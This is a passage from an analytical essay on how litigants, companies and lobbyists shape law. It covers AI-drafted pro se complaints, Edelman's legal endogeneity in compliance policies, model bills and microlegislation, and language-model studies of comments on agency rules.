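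In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints that resembled AI writing with others from the same period. The AI-like complaints cited law about 6.0 times per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. AI may have encouraged people with weaker claims to sue, so the higher dismissal rate does not show that it made the complaints worse. Only 47 of the AI-like cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, which is too few to say much about win rates.

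First-time plaintiffs filed 79 percent of the complaints that resembled AI-written text and 70 percent of the others, so AI is probably bringing one-shotters into court. They are not especially poor, though. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent after AI became available.

### How institutions respond to the volume

The additional work continues after someone files a complaint. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases without lawyers produced 38 percent more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI, and cases with lawyers produced 23 percent more. Meanwhile, under interim guidance from 2024, judges may not use AI to draft opinions. *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert for businesses from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that some judges call the trend an "existential threat" to the federal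 judiciary.

Similar surges have occurred in other countries. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. Some German social courts, for example, attribute much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Governments can add capacity by hiring staff or using AI themselves, or they can discourage requests by charging fees, setting limits or requiring people to appear in person. Such restrictions are much faster to introduce but make services harder to use. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

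The CFPB now tells people to dispute errors with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency, which it says follows the procedure Congress set for credit disputes. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* also reports stronger identity protections and a standard process for credit bureaus to follow. Identity checks may stop fake complaints without much burdening real people. But disputing the error with the bureau first adds a step at which a person with one wrong entry may give up, and it sends them back to the company they are complaining about.

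Galanter predicted something similar about overload. A repeat player can spread the expense of a fee or an extra procedure over many cases, while a one-shotter bears all of it in a single case. AI could therefore make complaints cheaper to write and still make it harder for one-shotters to get a remedy.

### What would show that the gap is closing

Higher win rates or larger settlements for one-shotters, against the same kinds of opponents and in cases of similar strength, would be better evidence than the number of filings. A court could test this by offering good AI help to a random half of the people who come without a lawyer, much as the Massachusetts experiments did with lawyers. Defendants would be worth studying too, because many people sued by debt collectors never answer the lawsuit and lose by default.

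Precedent would probably change more slowly. One sign of change would be more rulings against repeat players on questions where they used to settle every case that might set a precedent against them. That would require some plaintiffs, or an organization backing them, to refuse good settlement offers. In rulemaking, agencies would have to start changing final rules because of facts that individuals supplied, such as a neighbor's own exhaust readings.

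## How organizations come to define what counts as compliance

A firm can also influence what a law means by how it complies. Many statutes set a goal without explaining how to reach it, so firms work out the details, and judges and regulators may later accept their answer as what the law requires. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, and argued in *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (2004) that law tends to get its meaning from the organizations it is supposed to regulate.

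### From a vague law to an accepted practice

Edelman's main example is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. The statute does not define discrimination or set out how courts should recognize it. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, none of which it explicitly required.

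The same thing could happen with leaf blowers. Suppose the statute also tells manufacturers to take "reasonable steps" to keep hot mufflers from burning users. Nobody knows what that requires, perhaps because the manufacturers lobbied for a vague phrase. The largest manufacturer writes a burn-prevention policy, appoints a safety officer and opens a complaint line. Its lawyers and consultants describe this program at conferences and in newsletters, and the other three manufacturers copy it. Edelman calls such lawyers and consultants compliance professionals, and points out that they often exaggerate the legal danger, partly because doing so increases demand for their services.

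Managers then turn the law's aim into a business aim, which Edelman calls managerialization. The goal changes from preventing burns to preventing lawsuits, and the safety officer reports how many employees watched the training video instead of how many customers got hurt. In civil rights, managers came to talk about "diversity", which some of them stretched to cover differences in how people dress. A burned customer who calls the complaint line gets a decision from the company's own staff, and may never take the complaint outside the company.

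If the customer does sue, the company's lawyers present the program as proof that the company took reasonable steps. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, describes how judges gradually accepted this kind of argument in harassment cases. At first they occasionally mentioned grievance procedures in their decisions. Later they treated the procedures as relevant, but not enough to clear the employer. In 1998 the Supreme Court made them part of a formal defense, available to an employer that took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment if the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures. Under that wording, judges must still ask whether the procedure was any good.

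### How often judges looked behind the policy

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth suitable case from a legal database, and trained law students coded how the judges treated 45 kinds of structures, such as policies, offices and evaluation procedures. A judge "deferred" to a structure by using it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without really examining whether it worked.

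*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives examples of how courts have treated employers' own policies. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court still ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do." In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, by contrast, the employee won. Her employer said that its rule against nepotism barred her from a promotion because her husband worked there, but the judge found that the company had often ignored the rule for men with wives on the staff, and that the promotion would not have broken it.

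Deference became more common over time. It appeared in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Part of this increase may reflect that more employers had a policy to cite. But judges deferred most when the employee had little power or when they had to judge something they could not observe, such as the employer's intent. They were more likely to defer in cases about intentional discrimination than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had given them a reason to consider grievance procedures in harassment cases.

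Krieger and her coauthors used the same data to study who won. Each structure a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with an even chance, that would mean a fall from 50 to 25 percent. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. The association was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees.

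Deference may not be why the employees lost, because a judge might decide for the employer first and cite the policy afterwards to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, and when they looked only at rulings in which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favor. These checks make bias or deliberate pretext a less likely explanation. They can't rule out that judges saw less need to examine a policy when the employee's case was weak and would probably have failed anyway.

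Krieger and her coauthors reply that their argument does not depend on the direction of causation, because employers who read these opinions will conclude that a weak policy protects them. They seem right about what employers will conclude, but their reply does not show how many employees lost a case they should have won.

### The same pattern in privacy law

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applied the theory to American privacy rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, companies are supposed to consider the risks to the people whose data they hold. But lawyers and privacy staff told Waldman that many company programs focused more on the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

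A compliance document can rest on thin evidence, as one report about Google shows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main U.S. consumer protection agency, had ordered Google to have an independent assessor regularly review its privacy program. One assessment concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. The wording of that conclusion closely followed the FTC's order, and the assessment cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as support. The public version is redacted, so the assessor may have seen more evidence than it includes.

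Waldman's interviews show how symbolic compliance can arise in privacy law, but not how common it is. Waldman also met many privacy professionals who took their work seriously, and thinks companies' practices have not yet shaped privacy law as firmly as they shaped employment law.

### Policies that do some good

Some structures do change how organizations behave. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, objects that managerialization does not always harm equality at work. The best evidence for this in the literature on Edelman's theory is a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly. As Krieger and her coauthors summarize it, federal contractors that agreed to specific goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities ended up with more of them in management. Diversity training and networking programs did little, and may have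 hurt some minority groups.

There is a similar dispute about privacy. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Waldman dismisses impact assessments, audits and training as "window dressing", while another interviewee calls it "a false conclusion" that assessments are not working. An assessment that leads a company to stop collecting data it does not need has protected people, even if the company only wanted to avoid a fine. Privacy staff can also use the GDPR's maximum fine of 4 percent of global revenue to get executives' attention. Edelman herself allowed that law could produce real change by altering what managers regard as good management.

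The theory allows that compliance programs can be useful, but its more important claim is about why some of them spread. Dobbin, who helped to write the 2006 study, argues that symbolic measures persist because there is evidence that they work in court, whether or not they reduce discrimination. Courts could change this by asking for results, such as how often a company upheld complaints and what happened to the people who made them.

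### Changing the law without passing one

Legal endogeneity requires no new statute. Employers adopted grievance procedures, their lawyers cited them for years as a defense against harassment claims, and the Supreme Court accepted that defense in two cases, without Congress ever voting on it. A company that writes its own burn-prevention policy does not have to publish a proposal, respond to public comments or register as a lobbyist.

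The first steps can be quick. ProMarket reports that a trade association profiled 51 vendors of privacy compliance technology in 2017 and 192 in a later report, as companies responded to the GDPR. In employment law, courts took much longer to accept employers' definitions of compliance. The appeals court opinions in Edelman's sample showed no deference until 16 years after the Civil Rights Act, and the Supreme Court's decisions on grievance procedures came 18 years after that. Congress can pass a bill in less time, but a company's reading of the law affects its workers and customers from the day the company adopts it, and keeps affecting them unless somebody successfully challenges it.

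Very little of this is visible to the public. Anyone can read the manufacturer's eighty-page comment in the EPA's docket, but its burn-prevention policy may stay private until a lawsuit brings it out. Court records are also incomplete. Krieger and her coauthors suggest that lawyers may talk employees who never used the company's grievance procedure out of suing, and those disputes don't appear in any court opinion. Dobbin also reports that corporate lawyers settle cases that might produce precedents favorable to workers, as Galanter predicted. Researchers could measure judicial deference only by having people read a thousand opinions, which cover only the last stage of the process.

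### Cheaper paperwork

AI can now produce a polished first draft of the kind of document that many laws require in minutes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, lists impact assessments under the GDPR, conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems, and the audits that American financial laws require.

AI makes compliance documents cheaper to produce, but a safety officer with the power to stop a product still costs as much as before. This should lead to more compliance programs that exist mainly on paper. This is an inference from costs, and it has exceptions. For example, a small manufacturer that could never afford a compliance lawyer might use AI to learn about a hazard and fix it.

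If every company can have an excellent policy, having one reveals little about a company, and judges should give it less weight. They may not, because judges in the employment cases deferred more often as such policies became common, although those policies at least took people some effort to write.

AI also makes it easier to check whether a company follows its policy. An employee's lawyer could use it to compare a disciplinary policy with thousands of personnel records and find the cases in which managers ignored it. This would matter a great deal in court. In Krieger's data, the odds of at least a partial win were almost 70 times higher when a structure was found inadequate, though such a finding often nearly decides the case. But the employee first has to sue and obtain the records, which the company already has.

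### One template, many companies

Companies shared compliance templates long before they used AI. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and many corporations hired consultants to draft their new ethics codes. According to Dobbin, the consultants produced "one-size-fits-all guidelines with no teeth." Waldman describes software vendors that sell ready-made privacy programs that include policies and procedures.

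AI could make this sharing much harder to notice. If all four leaf-blower manufacturers ask the same model for a burn-prevention policy, they may well get four similar documents without talking to each other or hiring the same consultant. A court could then mistake the similarity for an industry custom.

In negligence cases, American courts generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, partly because it suggests that many experienced firms reached the same conclusion. If four companies use policies written by the same AI model, those policies reflect only one conclusion. Courts can also find that a customary practice falls short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for not having working radios, although most tugboats had none. A judge who knew that the four policies came from one model could likewise decide that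 the whole industry had done too little. The claim that AI templates will pass for custom is a prediction based on how companies used consultants' and vendors' templates.

### When AI learns the law from the companies it regulates

Edelman observed that people in organizations generally learn about law from compliance professionals, through journals, websites and workshops, rather than from statutes and cases. Language models learn from both kinds of text, but a model may well have been trained on many more human resources guides about harassment than court opinions. A manager who consults it might then get the answer that Title VII requires a written antiharassment policy. The statute doesn't require one, although a good policy can help an employer defend itself and some states have their own rules. If the manager adopts a policy and posts it online, the developer of the next model may collect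 it as training data.

The same problem could affect AI that checks compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) already tests how well language models assess whether AI systems comply with AI regulation. If a company's model and a regulator's model both learned from the same guides, the regulator's model might approve a document because it resembles other compliance documents. One could test for this by giving a model a well-written harassment policy with the defect from *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a rule that employees must first complain to their immediate supervisor, and checking whether the model flags the rule.

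Giving a model the statute and the relevant court decisions would correct some of these errors. This works best before courts accept the industry's view of the law. Once they do, their opinions contain that view, and a model that repeats it is describing the law accurately. An AI that follows the law could therefore end up following a standard that the regulated companies wrote, even if it never reads a compliance guide.

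## What studies of bills show about text supplied by lobbyists

Lobbyists' influence is easier to trace in bills than in compliance policies, because groups often write out the wording they want and researchers can compare it with what legislators introduce and pass.

### Requests and amendments in the 2009 health bill

In 2009, hundreds of interest groups sent written comments to the Senate Finance Committee as it worked on the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, linked the groups' requests to the legislation that followed, using data on 866 groups and 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, McKay used plagiarism detection software, among other methods, to find written evidence that senators had done what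 particular groups asked. She then added records of campaign contributions and of fundraisers that lobbyists hosted for senators.

About 41 percent of the preferences of groups that contributed appeared in the chairman's mark, the draft that the chair puts before the committee, compared with 22 percent for groups that did not contribute. A contribution also raised a group's predicted chance of getting a desired amendment from 7 to 26 percent.

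Most of these amendments never reached the bill. McKay reports in *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* that those backed by a group were twice as likely as other amendments to make it into the law.

These figures don't show that money caused the amendments. As Hall and Deardorff argued, lobbyists mostly work with legislators who already agree with them, so a senator might have offered the same amendment without the contribution. A group that can afford to contribute can probably also afford a better-written request. McKay found that lobbyists who gave while the committee was making its decisions did better than those who lobbied the same senators at the same time but didn't give. This makes it less likely that access alone explains the result, but the lobbyists who gave may also have cared more or worked harder.

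The matching text is better evidence for the simpler claim that groups' wording ends up in amendments. *Statutes and Special Interests* examined the testimony of 2,137 witnesses on 108 bills about Native American affairs, and also found similar and even identical language in amendments that members of Congress proposed.

McKay expects contributions to matter most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. The health bill fits this expectation, because contributions were more closely linked to amendments than to votes or floor debate. But *Vote Buying in the US Congress* links well-timed contributions to bills that passed narrowly, based on two decades of House votes, so money may also matter in some very public fights. However, according to a review by the Independent Institute, a think tank, one of the main themes of McKay's book is that lobbyists'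 money has little net effect on policy overall.

### How researchers trace copied bills

State legislatures provide far more bills to study. The best-known source of model legislation is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators write bills together. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that companies paid ALEC annual dues of $7,000 to $25,000, while legislators paid $50.

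One common way to detect copying is cosine similarity. A program counts how often each word appears in two texts, which gives two lists of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and then calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Suppose one bill consists of "blower" twice and "allowed" once, and another has the same words plus one "not". Their similarity is $5/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{6})$, or about 0.91. In a bill of several thousand words, the extra "not" would hardly affect the score, although it could reverse the meaning.

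*How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) used this method on state self-defense laws. Oklahoma's 2011 law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill and contained whole passages copied word for word. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because any two self-defense laws will share some vocabulary. Other researchers therefore look for matching sequences of words. *Text as Policy* tested such a method on 500,000 state bills and found that bills classified as covering the same policy tended to share text.

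The largest newspaper investigation, published in 2019 by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, compared nearly a million state and federal bills with known model legislation. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin started from nearly 1,000 leaked proposals by one business lobbying group and trained a classifier to find bills that shared the proposals' wording or underlying ideas.

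| Count | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim copies of model bills over eight years (Center for Public Integrity and partners) | at least 10,000 | more than 2,100 | about 21% |
| Bills derived from one business group's models, 1995–2013 (Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin) | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| ALEC's own claim for 2009 (Hertel-Fernandez) | 826 | 115 | 14% |

Most copied bills fail. The bills that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin identified made up about 0.8 percent of all bills introduced and 0.7 percent of those enacted, so they passed slightly less often than average. Supplying text clearly helps a group get its bill introduced, but these figures are not evidence that it improves the bill's chances after that.

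The totals are also a poor measure of how much the bills mattered. By the newspapers' count, more than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, while others did things like make it easier for members of the military to vote. One group of copies protected a single company, Crown Cork & Seal, from asbestos claims it had inherited through a merger. A Michigan senator who sponsored the bill there said, "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," and that it had nothing to do with any passion of his.

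A model bill often comes with other help, such as experts who testify for it. Legislators introduced ALEC's model bill on asbestos lawsuits in at least 32 states and enacted it in 12. It requires people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before they sue a company. The Colorado sponsor relied on experts to explain the bill at a hearing. One of them, a lawyer who testified for it in at least 13 states, was co-chairman of ALEC's task force on civil justice and a paid consultant to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The sponsor said he had not known about the lawyer's connection to the Chamber.

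### Who copies

Hertel-Fernandez expected legislators to rely on ALEC when they lacked the time and staff to write their own bills. He compared 231 enactments in 1995, listed on an internal ALEC scorecard, with a survey of legislators in 49 states. His model predicted 14 ALEC enactments in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in a state whose legislators spent the most. States that spent less per legislator on staff and other resources also enacted more ALEC bills.

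He found a similar pattern among individual legislators in ten states. Those who led no committees were predicted to take 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts, who usually have more staff. The gap was widest among the most conservative legislators, at 35 versus 10 percent, and disappeared among the most liberal, so extra staff would make little difference to legislators who never wanted ALEC's bills.

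Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that these are correlations, and committee leaders may also copy less because they have more experience. But legislators describe the same problem. An Oregon representative called ALEC "a great resource". His staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week.

Later studies mostly agree that less professional legislatures copy more. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, using almost two decades of data instead of one year, again found more business-derived bills where legislatures had few staff and short sessions. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies and scored their similarity to earlier states' laws on a 100-point scale. They predicted that a bill in New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature, would score 14 to 21 points higher than one in California,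 which has the most professional. They suspected that staff funding explained the difference, but the result for staff funding did not hold up in a check with weaker statistical assumptions.

Researchers agree less about which legislators copy. Jansa and Garrett report that the political scientist Mary Kroeger, contrary to Hertel-Fernandez, found that more experienced and better-resourced legislators were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Hansen and colleagues measured copying from other states rather than from lobbyists, although legislators who copy another state's bill may be copying a lobbyist's text without knowing it.

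Copying can also produce worse laws. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. In Route Fifty (2022), Jansa estimates that copied laws on subjects such as vaping, bullying and organ donation were about 12 percent less successful at achieving their aims.

### Automating microlegislation

Model bills are usually complete proposals, which opponents can at least find and read. The amendments McKay studied were often only a phrase, and she coined "microlegislation" for them. In their 2023 Schneier on Security essay, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier described how AI could produce such provisions automatically. They cited McKay's study as evidence that a computer could predict which amendments would succeed, and wrote that contributions had raised amendments' chances of passing. Her strongest result, however, was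 about which amendments senators offered.

The design has three parts. The first proposes small changes to a bill and predicts whether a reader would notice that they matter. For example, if a bill limits leaf blowers with engines of "25 cubic centimeters or more", it might change the wording to "more than 25", which would exempt a manufacturer's best-selling model with an engine of exactly 25 cubic centimeters. The second estimates how much each change would be worth to the client. The third plans how to get the best one passed, including which legislators to approach and where to contribute.

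In 2023, Sanders and Schneier thought existing AI could already handle drafting, but they called its use by moneyed interests hypothetical. AI drafting has since become ordinary, at least among legislators. Hult (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* that one South Dakota representative has asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills. Another used it to fit a proposed class of taxable property into the state's existing tax rules. A lobbyist can use a model in the same ways, and can also have it summarize an amended bill to check whether the summary mentions the lobbyist's change.

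Estimating who profits was harder. The essay said the real challenge was turning legal text into terms an economic model could use. By January 2025, Sanders and Schneier wrote in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI could reason in several steps over thousands of pages. They also reported that the U.S. House clerk's office was using AI to speed up cost estimates for bills and to work out how new bills relate to existing law. A company would need a similar analysis, combined with its own sales figures. Mistakes are still a risk. When the head of South Dakota's drafting office recently asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue, it cited a state law that did not exist, and after he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, which had no such law either.

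In 2023, Sanders and Schneier called full-scale use of AI for lobbying strategy "theoretical, but plausible". AI can now easily combine public records of votes, contributions and sponsorships, much as McKay did. But they leave out much of what a lobbyist knows, such as which senator owes a colleague a favor. McKay's results also suggest that a plan based on contributions would usually fail. A system that generated a million amendments would still need a legislator to offer each one, and the Finance Committee considered only 564 on one of the largest bills in decades.

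That limit is weaker in state legislatures, where many members sign on to bills they have not read. One Pennsylvania representative was surprised to learn from the newspapers that he had sponsored 72 copied bills, all but one as a co-sponsor. He had relied on short memos that left out the text and the names of those who wrote it. AI could help by reading every bill for him. Sanders and Schneier point out that it can detect when a bill repeats a list several times but leaves out one item once, which is the kind of change microlegislation depends on. They also warn that the same tools could help someone find or create loopholes.

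### Legislators with their own AI

If legislators copy lobbyists' text because they lack staff, AI could reduce their dependence on lobbyists. In Jacobsen's interview *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders said that AI could help legislators draft bills with "fewer strings attached" than a lobbyist's model bill. He cited a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, who used ChatGPT for help with a bill about water infrastructure. The council passed the bill in 2023 without knowing that AI had written it.

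In American statehouses, 44 percent of legislative staff used AI for work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024, according to a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. McNally, in *A State of the Art Welcome*, quotes one of the organization's staff saying that the true figure is probably higher, because the survey counts only people willing to admit using AI. The share of offices with a formal policy on AI use rose only from 20 to 23.5 percent. Massachusetts has given its legislative staff Microsoft Copilot, and staff of both parties in the Iowa House have used a specialized tool to analyze and track more than 2,000 bills.

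Much of this use is for research rather than drafting. Kansas legislators told reporters that they used chatbots to summarize bills before a vote and to learn about unfamiliar issues (Startland News, *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, 2026). The Kansas legislature's technology chief told KMUW (2026) that AI should not draft bills or amendments for the foreseeable future, because one added or missing "not" can change a bill's meaning.

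AI has also helped legislators challenge lobbyists. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) reports that Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, uses AI to check lobbyists' statements while they testify. "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies," she says. In South Dakota, a senator had two days to find out how other states handled people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used AI to find out where to look, and her research shaped amendments to a colleague's bill. Without AI, a busy legislator might have called an interest group instead.

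These cases show that AI can replace some of the research lobbyists provide, but not that legislators have started to use fewer bills supplied by lobbyists. There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect than the staffing studies suggest. ALEC also offers conferences, expert witnesses and lasting relationships, which Hertel-Fernandez considers essential to its success. And a legislator who asks a chatbot what other states have done may still get a lobbyist's text. If 12 states have enacted ALEC's asbestos bill, an accurate survey of state law will include it 12 times, possibly without mentioning ALEC.

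Researchers could compare copying before and after legislatures adopt AI, but their usual method may no longer work. The newspapers' algorithm looked for nearly identical text and missed bills that borrowed an idea in different words. AI can reword a model bill for each state in minutes, so the number of detected copies could fall even if lobbyists supplied as many bills as before. A classifier that also looks for shared ideas, like the one Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin built, would catch more of these bills but would have more trouble telling a reworded copy from a bill whose author had the same idea independently.

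## What studies of agency rules show about whose comments matter

Agencies usually publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule, so researchers can compare the three and look for changes that commenters asked for. The best-known result comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006). *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarizes it as finding that comments from businesses, but not from others, influenced the content of final rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies had found little evidence of such an advantage. According to *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015), part of the 2006 finding was that a large number of comments affects a rule more when they come from influential groups such as businesses.

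Most of these studies covered tens or hundreds of rules. Researchers can now use language models to analyze millions of comments, which makes much larger studies possible but adds new kinds of error.

### Following words from comments into rules

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (November 2026) released a collection of 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the researchers have not yet linked those to rules. Their results on influence come from the other agencies' comments, about 8.3 million of which have usable text.

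They first used language models to split each rule into provisions, each a single command, permission, condition or exception, such as "The restricted area is permanently closed for public use at all times." They also used the models to split each comment into claims that each make one point, and the agency's published explanation of the final rule into responses to particular points. They counted near-identical form letters as one comment.

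The next step is to link related pieces. One program converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the pieces closest to it in meaning. A second model scores each candidate pair, and a larger language model classifies every pair that scores above a low threshold as related or unrelated. This produced about a million links between claims and proposed provisions, 494,000 between claims and final provisions, and 206,000 between agency responses and comments.

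Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 comments linked to provisions that had changed, to see whether agencies used commenters' words. For provisions the agency had modified, the final rule used wording from 10.8 percent of the comments and addressed another 11.8 percent in the agency's own words. For provisions added after the proposal, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. The remaining comments were on the same topic but showed no sign of influence, or asked for something the agency rejected.

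These percentages cover only comments that the program had already linked to a changed provision, so they don't show that one comment in ten ends up in a rule. Only about 18 percent of all comments were linked to any agency response. The sample also had just 200 comments on added provisions, so the 26 percent could be off by about six points in either direction from chance alone. The figures combine all kinds of commenters, so they can't be used to test Yackee and Yackee's claim about business.

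### Errors in the matching

The second model in the chain is the weakest part. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its matches that are correct with the share of true matches it finds, was 0.69 out of a possible 1. It did better for some agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but scored below 0.1 for six others, including the Food and Drug Administration, where it was tested on at most 25 true matches. If it rates a true match too low, the match never reaches the larger model, and the agency may appear to have ignored a comment that it answered.

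The larger model's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. The researchers tested it on hand-checked matches from the FCC's 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, where the agency, unusually, had cited individual comments by number. At first the model accepted only 67 percent of these matches, because it tended to reject a match when the agency disagreed with the commenter. The figure rose to 96 percent after the researchers added an instruction that a response can address both supporters and opponents of a position. The full process found 88 percent of the known matches.

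Pairing proposed provisions with final ones caused more problems. When Spangher and colleagues had a model sort the provisions labeled "modified" by type of change, it put about a quarter of them in a category for pairs on different topics. The 10.8 percent figure is less reliable as a result, because it concerns modified provisions. A human reviewer who checked the labels for borrowed wording confirmed 80 percent of the cases the model had labeled as borrowed, but also found borrowed wording in most of the cases it had labeled otherwise. The true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

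### Borrowed words and actual influence

Even identical wording would not prove that the comment caused the change. Two of the eight strongest examples from Spangher and colleagues show why.

The FAA proposed a restricted area that could be active on any weekday with a week's notice. The final rule limited it to 36 days a year. A commenter had written almost the same phrase when describing how the area would be used, but had not asked for that limit. It had argued that such rare use called for a temporary flight restriction instead, which the FAA did not adopt. The number may well have come from the government's own plans.

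In the other example, the Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when their wheelchairs had been loaded and unloaded. A commenter, citing cost and technical difficulty, wanted to require notice only when a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes whether their wheelchair is on board, including whether it was too large to fit. The agency seems to have adopted the idea of warning passengers whose wheelchairs were left behind, but airlines must still notify those whose wheelchairs were loaded.

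Words can also match because the agency and the commenter both copied them from a statute, a court decision or a manufacturer's manual. An agency may have planned a change before it read the comment requesting it. But a comment can have a large effect without adding any words to the rule. If the EPA dropped its leaf-blower limit because of the manufacturer's burn tests, the final rule would contain no new sentence to compare with the firm's comment.

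The agencies' explanations provide somewhat better evidence. When an agency said that it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent when the agency disagreed. At least some of these comments probably made a difference, but an agency can also agree with a comment because it already held that view.

### Many changes where nobody commented

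Fan and Yao studied the EPA in more detail. They selected 36 rulemakings, 29 of which yielded usable data, and extracted 12,243 obligations from the proposed rules. An obligation is a single binding instruction, such as a deadline, a threshold or a reporting duty. They used a language model to identify which of 70,075 comments addressed which obligations.

The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed, and 51.5 percent of the others. Comments may have caused this difference, but it could also arise if controversial rules both draw more comments and change more. If the EPA rewrote 70 percent of a rule that drew thousands of comments and 50 percent of a rule that drew few, obligations with many comments would change more often on average, even if the agency had read none of the comments.

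Fan and Yao therefore compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for heavily commented obligations, but the data were also consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to almost three times the odds. The effect may be real, but this sample is too small to tell. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

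Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6 percent. Even if the EPA had revised all 684, about nine in ten of its revisions would have been to obligations nobody had commented on. Fan and Yao suggest other causes for the revisions, such as White House review, technical reconsideration, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

However, "nobody" here means nobody whose comment the researchers could read and match. More than half of the EPA comments in their larger collection consist only of an attached file, and the researchers recovered text from just 1,634 attachments in these rulemakings. Organizations often submit comments this way, so the manufacturer's eighty-page PDF could easily be missing. A comment can also affect an obligation it doesn't mention, such as by persuading the agency to delay the whole rule.

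Fan and Yao also found that, among the heavily commented obligations, minor edits made up a larger share of the EPA's revisions when most of the commenters were organizations (13 of 70) than when they were not (2 of 45). The other revisions were substantive. This is weak evidence that organizations get less, because Fan and Yao had to guess from the titles of comments which commenters were organizations. Under a stricter method, only 4 of 111 obligations had mostly organizational commenters. The comparison also rests on only 15 minor edits. The researchers' software had labeled 58 revisions minor, but human readers, who asked whether a company would have to behave differently, decided that most of those were substantive.

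Fan and Yao conclude that the main inequality arises before the agency responds, because not everyone can find the obligation that matters to them and write a specific objection to it. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

### Comments that get an answer but no change

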